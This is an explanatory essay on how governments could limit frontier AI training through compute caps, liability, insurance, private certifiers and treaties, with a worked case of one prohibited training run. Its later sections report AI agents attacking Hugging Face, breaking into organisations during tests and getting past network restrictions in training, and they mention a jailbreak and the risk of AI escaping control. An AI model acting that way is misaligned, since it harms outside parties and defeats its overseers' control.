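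This experiment supports the discovery reading, because the hit songs were partly undecided until people began to influence one another. Another of Sunstein's examples, described in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, fits the data reading better. In it, 160 research teams used machine learning and years of detailed records to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents, and their models did only slightly better than chance. Sunstein concludes that too many interacting causes shape a person's life for anyone to collect all the relevant data.

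He thinks algorithms can be useful. In a study of American bail decisions, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more defendants than judges did. It estimated risk across many cases better than the judges did, though it could not predict with certainty what any one defendant would do.

Sunstein's evidence weakens the case for a detailed five-year plan more than the case for an authority that adjusts as results come in. Markets can't reliably predict hit songs either, but they let many people try and then shift money towards whatever succeeds. Sunstein accepts that algorithms do better with a continuing supply of data, so an authority might copy some of this process. It would still need many people to be free to try things it had not thought of.

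### Rules, bans and central planning

Hayek accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, by which he meant general rules about how the world works. But he thought that choosing the experts would be difficult and that they would still lack knowledge of particular circumstances. For example, experts may well know that lead is poisonous without knowing how each paint factory could best replace it.

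Hayek also didn't count every government restriction as central planning, which he defined in the 1945 essay as "direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan". A ban on lead paint doesn't meet that definition, though the essay doesn't discuss bans of this kind. It removes one option from every manufacturer but leaves them to decide what to use instead, how much to make and what to charge. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek compared the market to a game of skill and luck played under rules, so he thought general rules were compatible with a market.

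His argument also depends on prices reflecting what matters. If a tin smelter poisons a river and owes nothing for the damage, the price of tin won't give buyers a reason to use less of it. A rule against the pollution, or a duty to pay for it, would supply information that the price leaves out.

Licensing is harder to reconcile with Hayek's view. His example of prevented competition was an economy in which only producers approved by the authorities could make a good. A limit on training that applied to every developer would therefore fit his argument better than letting officials choose which companies may build frontier AI, because the officials would have to guess what the rejected companies might have discovered.

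## How much an authority must know to use each instrument

An authority that limits frontier AI doesn't have to plan an economy, but it does have to choose numbers. A cap on training needs a figure in FLOP, and an insurance law needs one in dollars. Each instrument takes different knowledge:

| Instrument | To set it well | To enforce it | Who knows most now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | How much compute a dangerous model takes, how fast that amount falls, what the limit costs | Where the chips are and what they are computing | Developers, chip designers, cloud companies |
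| Rules on sites | Which places have enough power, can be defended and are easy to inspect | Who runs the site and who rents the chips | Grid operators, local officials, data-centre companies |
| Liability | What counts as harm and, for negligence, as reasonable care | What caused a particular harm and how large it was | Developers and victims |
| Compulsory insurance | How much damage is plausible and how much insurers can pay | Whether the developer has cover and the insurer is solvent | Insurers, though they have little past data |
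| Treaty | Everything a threshold requires, plus what other governments will accept | Whether another country is hiding chips or training runs | Each government, about its own country |

An authority must know the most in advance to use a treaty and the least to use liability, because a court can wait until harm has happened and then ask what caused it. An authority that regulates sites may struggle to get even basic facts, as Texas did when it tried to work out which planned data centres were real.

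### When to rely on the courts

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He thought the choice between them should depend on four factors:

1. whether companies or the authority know more about the risk
2. whether a company could pay for all the harm it caused
3. whether it might never face a lawsuit
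4. how much each system costs to run.

A developer usually knows its own model better than any official does, which favours liability. Under liability, the developer can choose the cheapest precaution that works, whereas a regulator might require the wrong one. This advantage is smaller for catastrophic risks. Government biologists may be better placed than a developer to judge how much its model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, and nobody has good evidence on how likely an AI is to escape human control.

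The possibility of catastrophic harm strengthens the case for regulation over lawsuits, because no developer could pay for $1 trillion of damage. The developer responsible might also escape a lawsuit if victims could not prove which model caused the harm.

The comparison on cost is less clear. Shavell (2012) points out that a court examines a company's precautions only after harm, while a regulator also has to check companies that harm nobody. Suppose developers carry out 200 large training runs a year and a thorough examination of each costs $5 million. A regulator would spend $1 billion examining them all. If two of them caused harm, courts would spend $10 million examining those two. But lawsuits also waste money. Ball (2025) says in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that only about half of what American courts award in injury cases reaches the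 victims. A federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines delivers about 85 percent.

Shavell concluded that governments had made broadly sensible choices, leaving typical accidents mainly to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. The same division would suit AI fairly well. If a faulty chatbot costs a business $50,000, the business knows whom to sue and the developer can pay. But liability alone is not enough for a disaster that could bankrupt the developer.

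A tax on risky work could provide some of that help. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011), Shavell notes that a state must estimate the expected harm to set a tax, but not to impose liability, because liable companies pay only for harm that occurs. In his model, the state should use liability as fully as possible and add a tax only for harm that might never lead to a lawsuit. If a project's expected harm were $10 million and victims could sue successfully three-quarters of the time, the tax would be $2.5 million. Liability would miss much more of the harm from an AI catastrophe, so the authority would have to estimate most of the expected harm.

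### Weitzman's comparison of prices and caps

A compute cap limits the quantity of compute. A tax on each FLOP would put a price on it, and an insurance premium that rose with the size of the training run would do roughly the same. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that an authority needs exactly the same information to choose the right price as to choose the right quantity, though people who accept Hayek's argument might expect setting a price to require less. He also noted that private companies almost never run their own divisions by setting internal prices, although they could.

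The two methods differ in what happens when the authority has misjudged the cost of complying. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity limit is:

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

The formula treats the thing being controlled as a good. For AI, that means restraint, such as compute that developers could have used for training but didn't. The symbols have these meanings:

- Δ is the expected advantage of the price. If it is negative, the cap is better.
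- σ² is the variance of the authority's error about the marginal cost of restraint, which is the cost of one more unit.
- *C*″ is how quickly that marginal cost rises as developers hold back more.
- *B*″ is how quickly the marginal benefit changes. It is negative because each extra unit of restraint does less good than the one before.

Suppose *C*″ is 1 and the true marginal cost is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than the authority expects, so σ² is 4. Under a cap, developers hold back the same amount either way. Under a tax, they hold back two units less if restraint turns out to be expensive and two units more if it turns out to be cheap. This flexibility saves money, but the public can no longer count on a fixed amount of restraint:

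| | *B*″ = −0.5 | *B*″ = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost saved by using a price | 2 | 2 |
| Average benefit lost because restraint varies | 1 | 8 |
| Advantage of the price (Δ) | 1 | −6 |

The price works better than the cap when the marginal benefit changes slowly, but worse when it changes quickly. Its advantage over the cap is 0.25σ² in the first case and −1.5σ² in the second.

A possible catastrophe favours setting a fixed limit over setting a price. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency airlift. Offering a price for flights would attract the cheapest planes, but too few might come, so ordering a fixed number is safer. If a model trained above a certain size would escape human control, exceeding that size slightly could be as disastrous as exceeding it by a lot. A tax would let the developer choose the model's size, and a rich developer might pay the tax and train the larger model.

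But this argument depends on the authority knowing roughly where the danger begins. Suppose a catastrophe with a harm of 100 would happen above some level of compute, and that level is equally likely to be anywhere within a range of ten units. Each unit of restraint within the range then reduces expected harm by 10. The marginal benefit is constant across the range, so *B*″ is zero and the formula favours the price.

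The choice between a cap and a price also depends on the probability of a catastrophe. If *B*″ is −4 for someone who puts the probability at 10 percent, it is −0.4 for someone who puts it at 1 percent and agrees about everything else. The first person should choose the cap and the second the price; the better choice changes at 2.5 percent. Disagreement about the probability matters because a higher probability makes the marginal benefit fall more steeply. Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the general level of the benefits hurts both methods equally and so doesn't affect the choice. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by more than a factor of ten, so they can't settle the choice with this formula.

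Weitzman thought that planners who were unsure of the slopes of the marginal cost and benefit curves would often prefer quantities, because there are more ways for a price to go disastrously wrong. Climate change is an exception. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that a few years of carbon emissions add little to the total already in the atmosphere, so the marginal benefit of cutting them is nearly flat and a tax is better. A price might also be better if the danger from AI grew gradually as capable models spread.

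The number of developers also affects the result, because a uniform price leads those who can cut back most cheaply to do most of the cutting. With five developers whose costs varied independently, a price would be slightly better than a cap even when *B*″ is −4. But frontier developers buy similar chips and use similar methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together. In this example, a correlation above about 0.06 would make the cap better.

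With the meters available in 2026, a training cap is easier to enforce than a tax. An inspector only has to establish whether a run exceeded the cap, while a tax collector needs each developer's total. Weitzman notes that a price works badly when an inspector can easily tell whether a company has met a standard but can't measure by how much.

A government could also combine the two, for instance by capping the largest training runs and charging risk-based premiums below the cap. In theory, the best combination does at least as well as either method alone. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019), which Weitzman co-wrote, finds that when jurisdictions' pollution affects one another, each should still choose its instrument according to its own costs and benefits. Two governments that disagreed about the danger of AI could therefore have good reasons to prefer different instruments,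 which would make it harder to agree on a common cap.

### Critics who think authorities know too little

Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, has long argued for what he calls "permissionless innovation". He would let people experiment with new technology by default and deal with problems as they arise, unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He thinks rules designed around the worst cases also prevent beneficial inventions, because nobody can tell in advance which experiments will succeed.

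Robin Hanson argues in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026) that an authority trying to control AI of any given power would have to watch more companies and countries every year, because more of them could afford it. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a plausible range of threefold to thirtyfold. At the central rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost $10,000 in two years. The authority might start by monitoring specialised chips and end up monitoring ordinary computers.

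Hanson also sees no clear line between AI and other software. A regulator could define AI by the structure of today's models, but developers might get the same abilities from a different structure. He expects the regulator to expand its scope, as many agencies have done even when technology and public opinion were stable. He thinks regulating only the most powerful models wouldn't prevent this, because if the rules held those models back, more and more developers would catch up and come under the rules too.

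Hanson thinks AI regulation would in effect require a world government, because so many countries would have to obey. So far, global regulators have mostly had weak powers. He adds that regulation works best when it responds to specific things that have gone wrong, and worst when it addresses vague fears about a changing technology.

Hanson's last objection is that people mostly learn to control things by trying to control examples of them, so preventing powerful AI from existing would also prevent people from learning how to control it. He sees little sign that better methods of control are close, and expects a "pause" to last a long time. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* raises a similar concern, that a government might introduce a temporary pause and then keep extending it. It compares this with Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy.

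Dean Ball, who has worked at several research institutes that favour limited government, offers some evidence that controls expand. Within about two years, American export controls grew from limits on a narrow range of chips for China to the worldwide Diffusion Rule. The government has since repealed that rule, so controls can also shrink. But the replacement requires even more local knowledge, because suppliers must find out about data centres' customers.

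Ball also argues that individual models are a poor target for regulation, because developers update them almost weekly and may eventually let them learn continuously. He would regulate frontier companies instead. An authority could then examine everything a company does without deciding in advance which models are dangerous, but it would have to decide which companies are at the frontier.

### Replies to the knowledge objection

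A ban arguably demands less of a government than supervision does. The forum post *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* summarises the economist's case for relying on competition and the rule of law instead of rules made in advance. A reader who broadly agreed with Cochrane nevertheless favoured an international pause, because it would require less government competence on technical details. An inspector enforcing a cap has to know whether a training run was too large, but doesn't have to judge whether each model is safe, as a supervisor does.

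That reply works better for enforcing a cap than for choosing one. Neither the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed cap nor California's far higher reporting threshold is based on a measurement of where danger begins. An authority can compensate by setting the cap very low, but it then bans more harmless work. If it exempts useful projects, officials have to judge individual models again.

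Another reply is that the market lacks some of this knowledge too, because the price of an AI service leaves out harm to outsiders. Weil gives the example of a rogue model that attacks an unconnected company. The model's customers lose nothing, so they have little reason to pay for a safer one. This justifies some intervention, but the authority still has to estimate the harm to decide how much, because no market price includes it.

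Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect some risks altogether. They argue that early rules can aim to produce the missing evidence. A duty to report large training runs and incidents would do this without requiring anyone to know a safe threshold. It would also partly address Hanson's complaint about vague fears, as the reports on the Hugging Face attack already do.

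Hanson's point about learning applies most strongly to a ban on all powerful AI. Under a cap on new training, researchers could still study existing models, though they might miss problems that appear only in larger ones. A reader of Hanson's post replied that developers have safety ideas they haven't properly used, and guessed that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race comes from careless mistakes. If so, slowing down could reduce the risk even if researchers discovered nothing new.

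Chemical weapons inspectors already cover a worldwide industry without a world government. But no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, which supports Hanson's view that global regulators are weak. Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem could justify unreliable and damaging remedies, so his disagreement with supporters of a pause is partly about how likely AI systems are to escape control and seize power.

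### Private certifiers and insurers

If officials know too little to judge frontier models, the government could pay or license someone else to judge them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. The government would license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to choose one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and could invent better ways to check models. This applies Hayek's idea that competition is a way of discovering knowledge to regulation.

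In Ball's version, joining would be voluntary and would work like this:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry.
2. A developer chooses one of them and agrees to meet its published safety standards.
3. The private body audits the developer once a year and can withdraw its certificate.
4. While certified, the developer can't be sued for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
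5. If the private body neglects its duties, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses protection.

The threat of losing protection is supposed to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. If one customer's badly checked model caused a disaster, the certifier's other customers would lose protection too. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. If one certifier covered most of the leading developers, a government might well hesitate to withdraw their protection.

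Ball thinks developers need protection from lawsuits because AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity, and power companies don't pay for crimes their customers commit. He also expects judges and juries without special expertise to make unpredictable decisions. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) offers some support, with a model in which court mistakes can discourage activities that benefit society more than the companies involved. In the model, it is sometimes best to exempt a company that meets a safety standard from liability, and sometimes only to reduce its penalties. But this protection is riskier when the certifier may be wrong about a catastrophe. Ball would consider limiting it, for instance to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage.

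Weil objected in July 2026 that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. He compared private certifiers with the credit-rating agencies, which competed for banks' business before the 2008 financial crisis and rated securities too generously. The government could revoke a lenient certifier's licence, but it would need enough expertise to question the certifier's technical judgments. With that expertise, it would have less reason to use private certifiers.

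Supporters of certification often point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they would have to pay if electrical equipment burned buildings down. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but their customers want safe products for their own protection. People harmed by someone else's AI have no such influence over the developer. Weil would therefore have insurers do the checking:

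| | Private certifier | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The developer | The developer |
| What it loses by being too lenient | Its reputation and perhaps its licence | Money, up to the limit of the policy |
| What the government must judge | Whether the certifier's technical work is good | How much cover to require and whether the insurer can pay |
| Effect on liability | Ball's plan removes some of it | The developer stays liable |
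| Main weakness | Developers can shop for leniency | A disaster may cost far more than the policy |

Weil has the better argument on incentives, at least for losses an insurer can afford. But his hope that officials would not have to judge models themselves seems too optimistic. To choose between requiring $50 million and $10 billion of cover, officials need some idea of how much damage a model could do. The public oversight he wants for the most extreme risks would take expertise too.

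Connecticut already plans to test certification under a law passed in spring 2026, which lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five private certifiers. Their certificates will help a company in court without fully protecting it, so the test may show whether certifiers compete on quality or leniency. It will provide little evidence about catastrophes unless one happens.

### The risk of concentrating power

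Some critics would oppose central control of compute even if the authority knew everything it needed to. An agency that could see every large computation and stop any of them would have great power over companies, researchers and political opponents, and better monitoring would increase that power.

Ball warns that chips that report on their users' work would have a built-in security weakness, and at worst would let the government spy on all AI computing. Chinese hackers reportedly got into American telephone networks through systems that the law required for police wiretaps. He also describes a more ambitious idea, a government "compute reserve" that would adjust the world's supply of computing power much as a central bank adjusts the money supply.

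The power could also serve private interests. Ball expects lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies to lobby a central AI regulator for protection from competition, perhaps by asking it to require that a licensed professional review an AI's work. He thinks elected legislatures should decide such disputes openly. A government might also exempt its own military and intelligence agencies from a limit on training, and would then have stronger AI than anyone it governed.

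Supporters of limits reply that unlimited development also concentrates power. Only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and the first to build a much more capable AI might gain more power than any regulator has. A cap that applied equally to companies and government agencies would restrain them all and give officials less discretion than a licensing system, which they could use to reward friendly companies and refuse their rivals.

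Safeguards in the design of the controls would also make abuse harder. An authority could collect FLOP totals or hashes instead of users' data, and one body could run the sensors while another decided on penalties. Courts could review any order to stop a training run. Under a treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would see the same evidence, so neither government could easily hide an exemption for itself. But a government that controlled both the agency and the courts could still remove these safeguards.

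## One prohibited training run under each instrument

Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a developer starts one on 32,000 chips, enough to finish in 90 days. Each day adds about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a little over 1 percent of the total. An authority that notices the run on the second day can prevent nearly all of the training, but if it investigates for three months before acting, the model will be finished.

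The run could take place in an American company's data centre in the United States, in Malaysia on chips that a local developer rents from an American cloud company, or in a rival state's data centre on chips made in that state. The table assumes that every instrument exists in law and works as intended, and that all three governments have joined a treaty. In December 2026 most of the instruments were still proposals.

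| | American company, United States | American operator, Malaysia | Rival state, domestic chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | The AI authority knows of 32,000 chips at one address before the run | US officials know the same, if the chips answer location checks | Outsiders learn nothing |
| Metering | The authority sees signs of training within a day | Malaysia sees them within a day, Washington only if Malaysia agrees | Only the rival government sees them |
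| Siting rules | The grid operator knows of a 45 MW load months ahead | Malaysia knows of the load and the imported chips months ahead | The rival government knows, and satellites may show the building |
| Insurance | An insurer learns of the plan before the start, if the developer applies | The same, if the operator must ask customers for proof of cover | Nothing, if the state covers its own risks |
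| Treaty | Other members get advance notice and can inspect | Other members get notice from Malaysia or Washington | Inspectors may know within a day at a declared site, or never at a hidden one |
| Who can order a stop | The authority or a court | Washington through the operator, or Malaysia through permits and electricity | Only the rival government |
| What would defeat the order | A law that covers only finished runs, or a saved copy of the model sent elsewhere | A customer that takes its saved model to another operator | A government that wants the run to finish |

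### In the United States

The authority's hardest task would be telling an illegal run from a legal one. A registry would show it where the chips were, and a power meter would probably show within a day that the chips were training something. But a legal run that will end at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP looks the same as the illegal one for the first 81 days. If the law bans only exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the developer would not break it until the last day, when the model is ready.

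The law would therefore have to make developers declare the size of a run in advance, and forbid them from starting one that is too large. The declaration would also make the other evidence more useful. A developer that declared 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would need these chips for only about nine days, so an inspector who saw training still running in the third week would have good reason to visit.

Without a declaration, the authority would learn little from current rules. The Chip Security Act would cover only exported chips. The grid operator would know about the site's electricity use but not its purpose. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), a House bill would require operators of AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency once a year. This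 site would use only about 45 MW. Even if it were large enough to be covered, a report on a run that ended in March might not arrive until the following year, and the agency could impose a penalty only if the report was six months late.

An insurer could learn about the run before any official did, but only if the developer told the truth. A developer that planned to break the law could describe a smaller run or go uninsured. Whoever asked for its proof of insurance would also have to check that the policy covered a run of this size.

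Once the authority knew about the run, it could probably stop the chips quickly, because the company, its staff and its power supply are all within reach of American courts. Containing the model would be harder. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so a developer stopped on day 60 of a 90-day run would still have a model that was two-thirds trained, and could finish it in another 30 days on a similar cluster abroad. An effective order would have to cover the saved copies too, and the authority could not easily rule out that someone had already sent one abroad.

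### In a host country

Washington and the Malaysian government could each stop the run, so the outcome depends more on whether either of them finds out in time.

The cloud company has the best information, because it bills the customer for every chip. If it had to warn the authorities when a customer had used half the compute for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run, the warning would come on day 45. A 10 percent threshold would bring the warning forward to day nine, but would also flag many more law-abiding customers.

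Washington's legal power is less certain than its practical power. The Commerce Department's November rule restricts rentals to companies with headquarters in China and other arms-embargoed countries, so it would not cover a Malaysian developer with no such ties. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, might cover one. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the act would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled equipment whose use could seriously threaten American national security or foreign policy. Commerce would still have to decide that a large training run by a friendly country's company was such a threat.

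The Megaspeed case suggests that officials may also act too slowly. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce agents spent months investigating the Singaporean company for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to named companies, on 23 November 2026. A developer could have completed three 90-day runs between the referral and the listing. Proving smuggling takes more evidence than checking a customer's bill, so a well-designed stop order could be much faster, but it would need a deadline measured in days.

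### In a rival state

If the training run used domestic chips, an outside government would lose most of its means of detecting or stopping it. The chips would not be on an American registry or covered by Nvidia's location checks, no American company would run the site, and Washington could not threaten to withhold an export licence.

How soon China could rely on its own chips is disputed. Muhammad Amir notes in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. That is technical progress, but it is poor evidence that China can make AI chips in large numbers. If domestic chips were half as fast as an H100 and used as much power, the run would need 64,000 of them and about 90 MW, and the site would be easier to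 see from space.

Selling American chips to China would preserve some US influence. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments. If each chip matched an H100, they would be enough for 27 runs of this size at once. The United States could have required location checks on the chips, but it would also have supplied the means to break the limit.

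A treaty is the only instrument in the table that would let outsiders see inside the rival's data centre. It would work best if a private company in the rival country had started the run against its government's wishes, because the government could then order it to stop as easily as Washington could order a company at home. If the government itself wanted the model, sanctions would probably work too slowly to stop the run.

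The remaining option is sabotage, or the threat of it. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which countries hold back because rivals would disrupt any project that went too far. This arrangement would be stable only if each country could see the others' projects and disrupt them. Security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival governments to get in. They think both conditions probably hold while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but could stop holding later. They also rate the risk of war as high.

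### How the instruments depend on one another

Most of the instruments need a chip registry. If a data centre holds 32,000 chips but sends meter readings for only 20,000, the other 12,000 could be training a second model. Only an authority with a reliable count would know that readings were missing. Treaty inspectors need the same count, since they start from each country's declaration.

Insurers depend on metering. To set a premium, they need to know how much training a developer does and how often something goes wrong. To enforce the policy, they need to detect runs that it doesn't cover. Without meters or inspections of their own, they can rely only on what the developer tells them. Meter records would also help a court decide whose model caused a harm, which is often the hardest part of a liability claim to prove.

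Metering in turn depends on someone with the power to require it. Siting rules can require it at new data centres, but existing ones would need a separate law.

A treaty depends on all of these and on national law. If the President promised other countries that no American company would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, he would still need a statute that let an official stop a company from doing so. China would need domestic rules too, although its government can probably give its companies orders with less legal preparation.

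Some combinations look stronger than they are. With a registry and meters but no power to stop a run, the authority could detect the run but not prevent it from finishing. With insurance and liability but no meters, it would learn of the run only from the developer or from an accident. If the United States had every domestic instrument but no treaty, it could stop the runs in the first two columns but do very little about the third.

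Even all the instruments together would miss some runs. A developer could spread the chips over many small sites, which a treaty that monitored only large data centres would not cover. A registry would list chips that had arrived legally, but not smuggled ones.

### The order that shut down Anthropic's models

The American government halted some frontier AI work in 2026 without using any of these instruments in the way their supporters propose. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest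 AI models offline* (2026) had reported the shutdown by shortly after midnight.

The government cited "national security authorities", but it is unclear which statute it relied on. American export law can treat giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the country as an export, which would explain why the order applied to people in the United States. Anthropic said the letter did not detail the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that the company said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

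Commerce lifted the controls and Anthropic restored access by 1 July, so the suspension lasted less than three weeks. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department still had not explained the controls. The article also notes that the Pentagon had earlier flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, so the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for imposing them.

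The order worked quickly because Anthropic was an American company, ran the models on servers it controlled and complied despite its objections. Anthropic had announced the models, so officials didn't need to track chips or meter computing to find them. These conditions would not help officials find a secret training run. An export order might not stop one either, since a run by American staff on American soil sends nothing to foreigners. The June order did not restrict Anthropic's other models or require the company to stop training.

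Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in statute, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order for voluntary government vetting of advanced models before release. LawAI also wants new legislation, because it sees a serious problem in the government relying on legal powers that were never designed for frontier AI and give the company no due process.

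### The developers' own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training without being ordered to. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

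OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to an agent that got past network restrictions during a training run. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

Both companies acted because they had seen their own systems do things they had not authorised. Fear of lawsuits or new laws may have contributed, but no regulator, insurer or treaty required the pauses. The companies also knew exactly which runs to stop, which any outside authority would find harder to establish because reinforcement learning and ordinary use of a model can produce similar power-meter readings.

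But each company decided what its pause covered and when it ended, and OpenAI complained that it could not tell whether its rivals were being as careful. Trustworthy meters could have let each company prove to the others that its chips were idle or doing permitted work. A developer determined to finish the 90-day run would still have no reason to pause.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require outside audits of the largest developers, might give the government clearer power to stop such a developer. The version introduced in July, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or "initiated training of", a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The bill would therefore apply to the developer from the first day of training, if someone could show how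 large the run was meant to be.

The July version doesn't ban runs above that size. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a present or impending risk that it will help cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The process would go like this:

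1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem.
2. The provisional order expires after 45 days. To continue, the Secretary needs a written finding and a final order, which lasts 90 days.
3. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
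4. The Secretary can renew the final order only with a fresh finding, and must lift it once the danger has passed.

A provisional order issued on the second day would expire around day 47, with nearly all of the training still to do. A final order could follow, but the Secretary might struggle to show that an untested model, only about 2 percent trained, was about to cause a catastrophe. The penalty is up to $10 million a day for each violation. A developer that ignored the order until the run finished might owe about $880 million, slightly less than the price of 32,000 H100s at $30,000 each. A rich company could afford that, but wilful violations would also be a crime, which would probably deter its managers more.

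On 19 November Trahan, a Democrat, released a summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Kasanmascheff reports that the bill would put independent assessors on site at developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI in three years, and give them access to staff and unreleased models. The developers would choose the assessors at first, and Commerce would assign them once enough were available. If an assessor found a problem and the company failed to fix it, Commerce could, after notice and a hearing, order the company to act.

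On-site assessors would probably learn of a forbidden run sooner than anyone reading a power meter. But a newer company that had bought only the 32,000 chips would have spent about $1 billion on them, so it might have no assessor. Kasanmascheff's account doesn't mention the emergency orders, so it is unclear whether they are still in the new draft. An order that had to wait for an assessment, a chance to respond and a hearing could easily take longer than 90 days.

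Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The superintelligence bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar comes closest to banning the run outright, because it would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public.

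Lau and colleagues say Trahan may go ahead without the FRONTIER Act's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. That is enough to pass the bill in the House, but ending debate in the Senate generally takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers.
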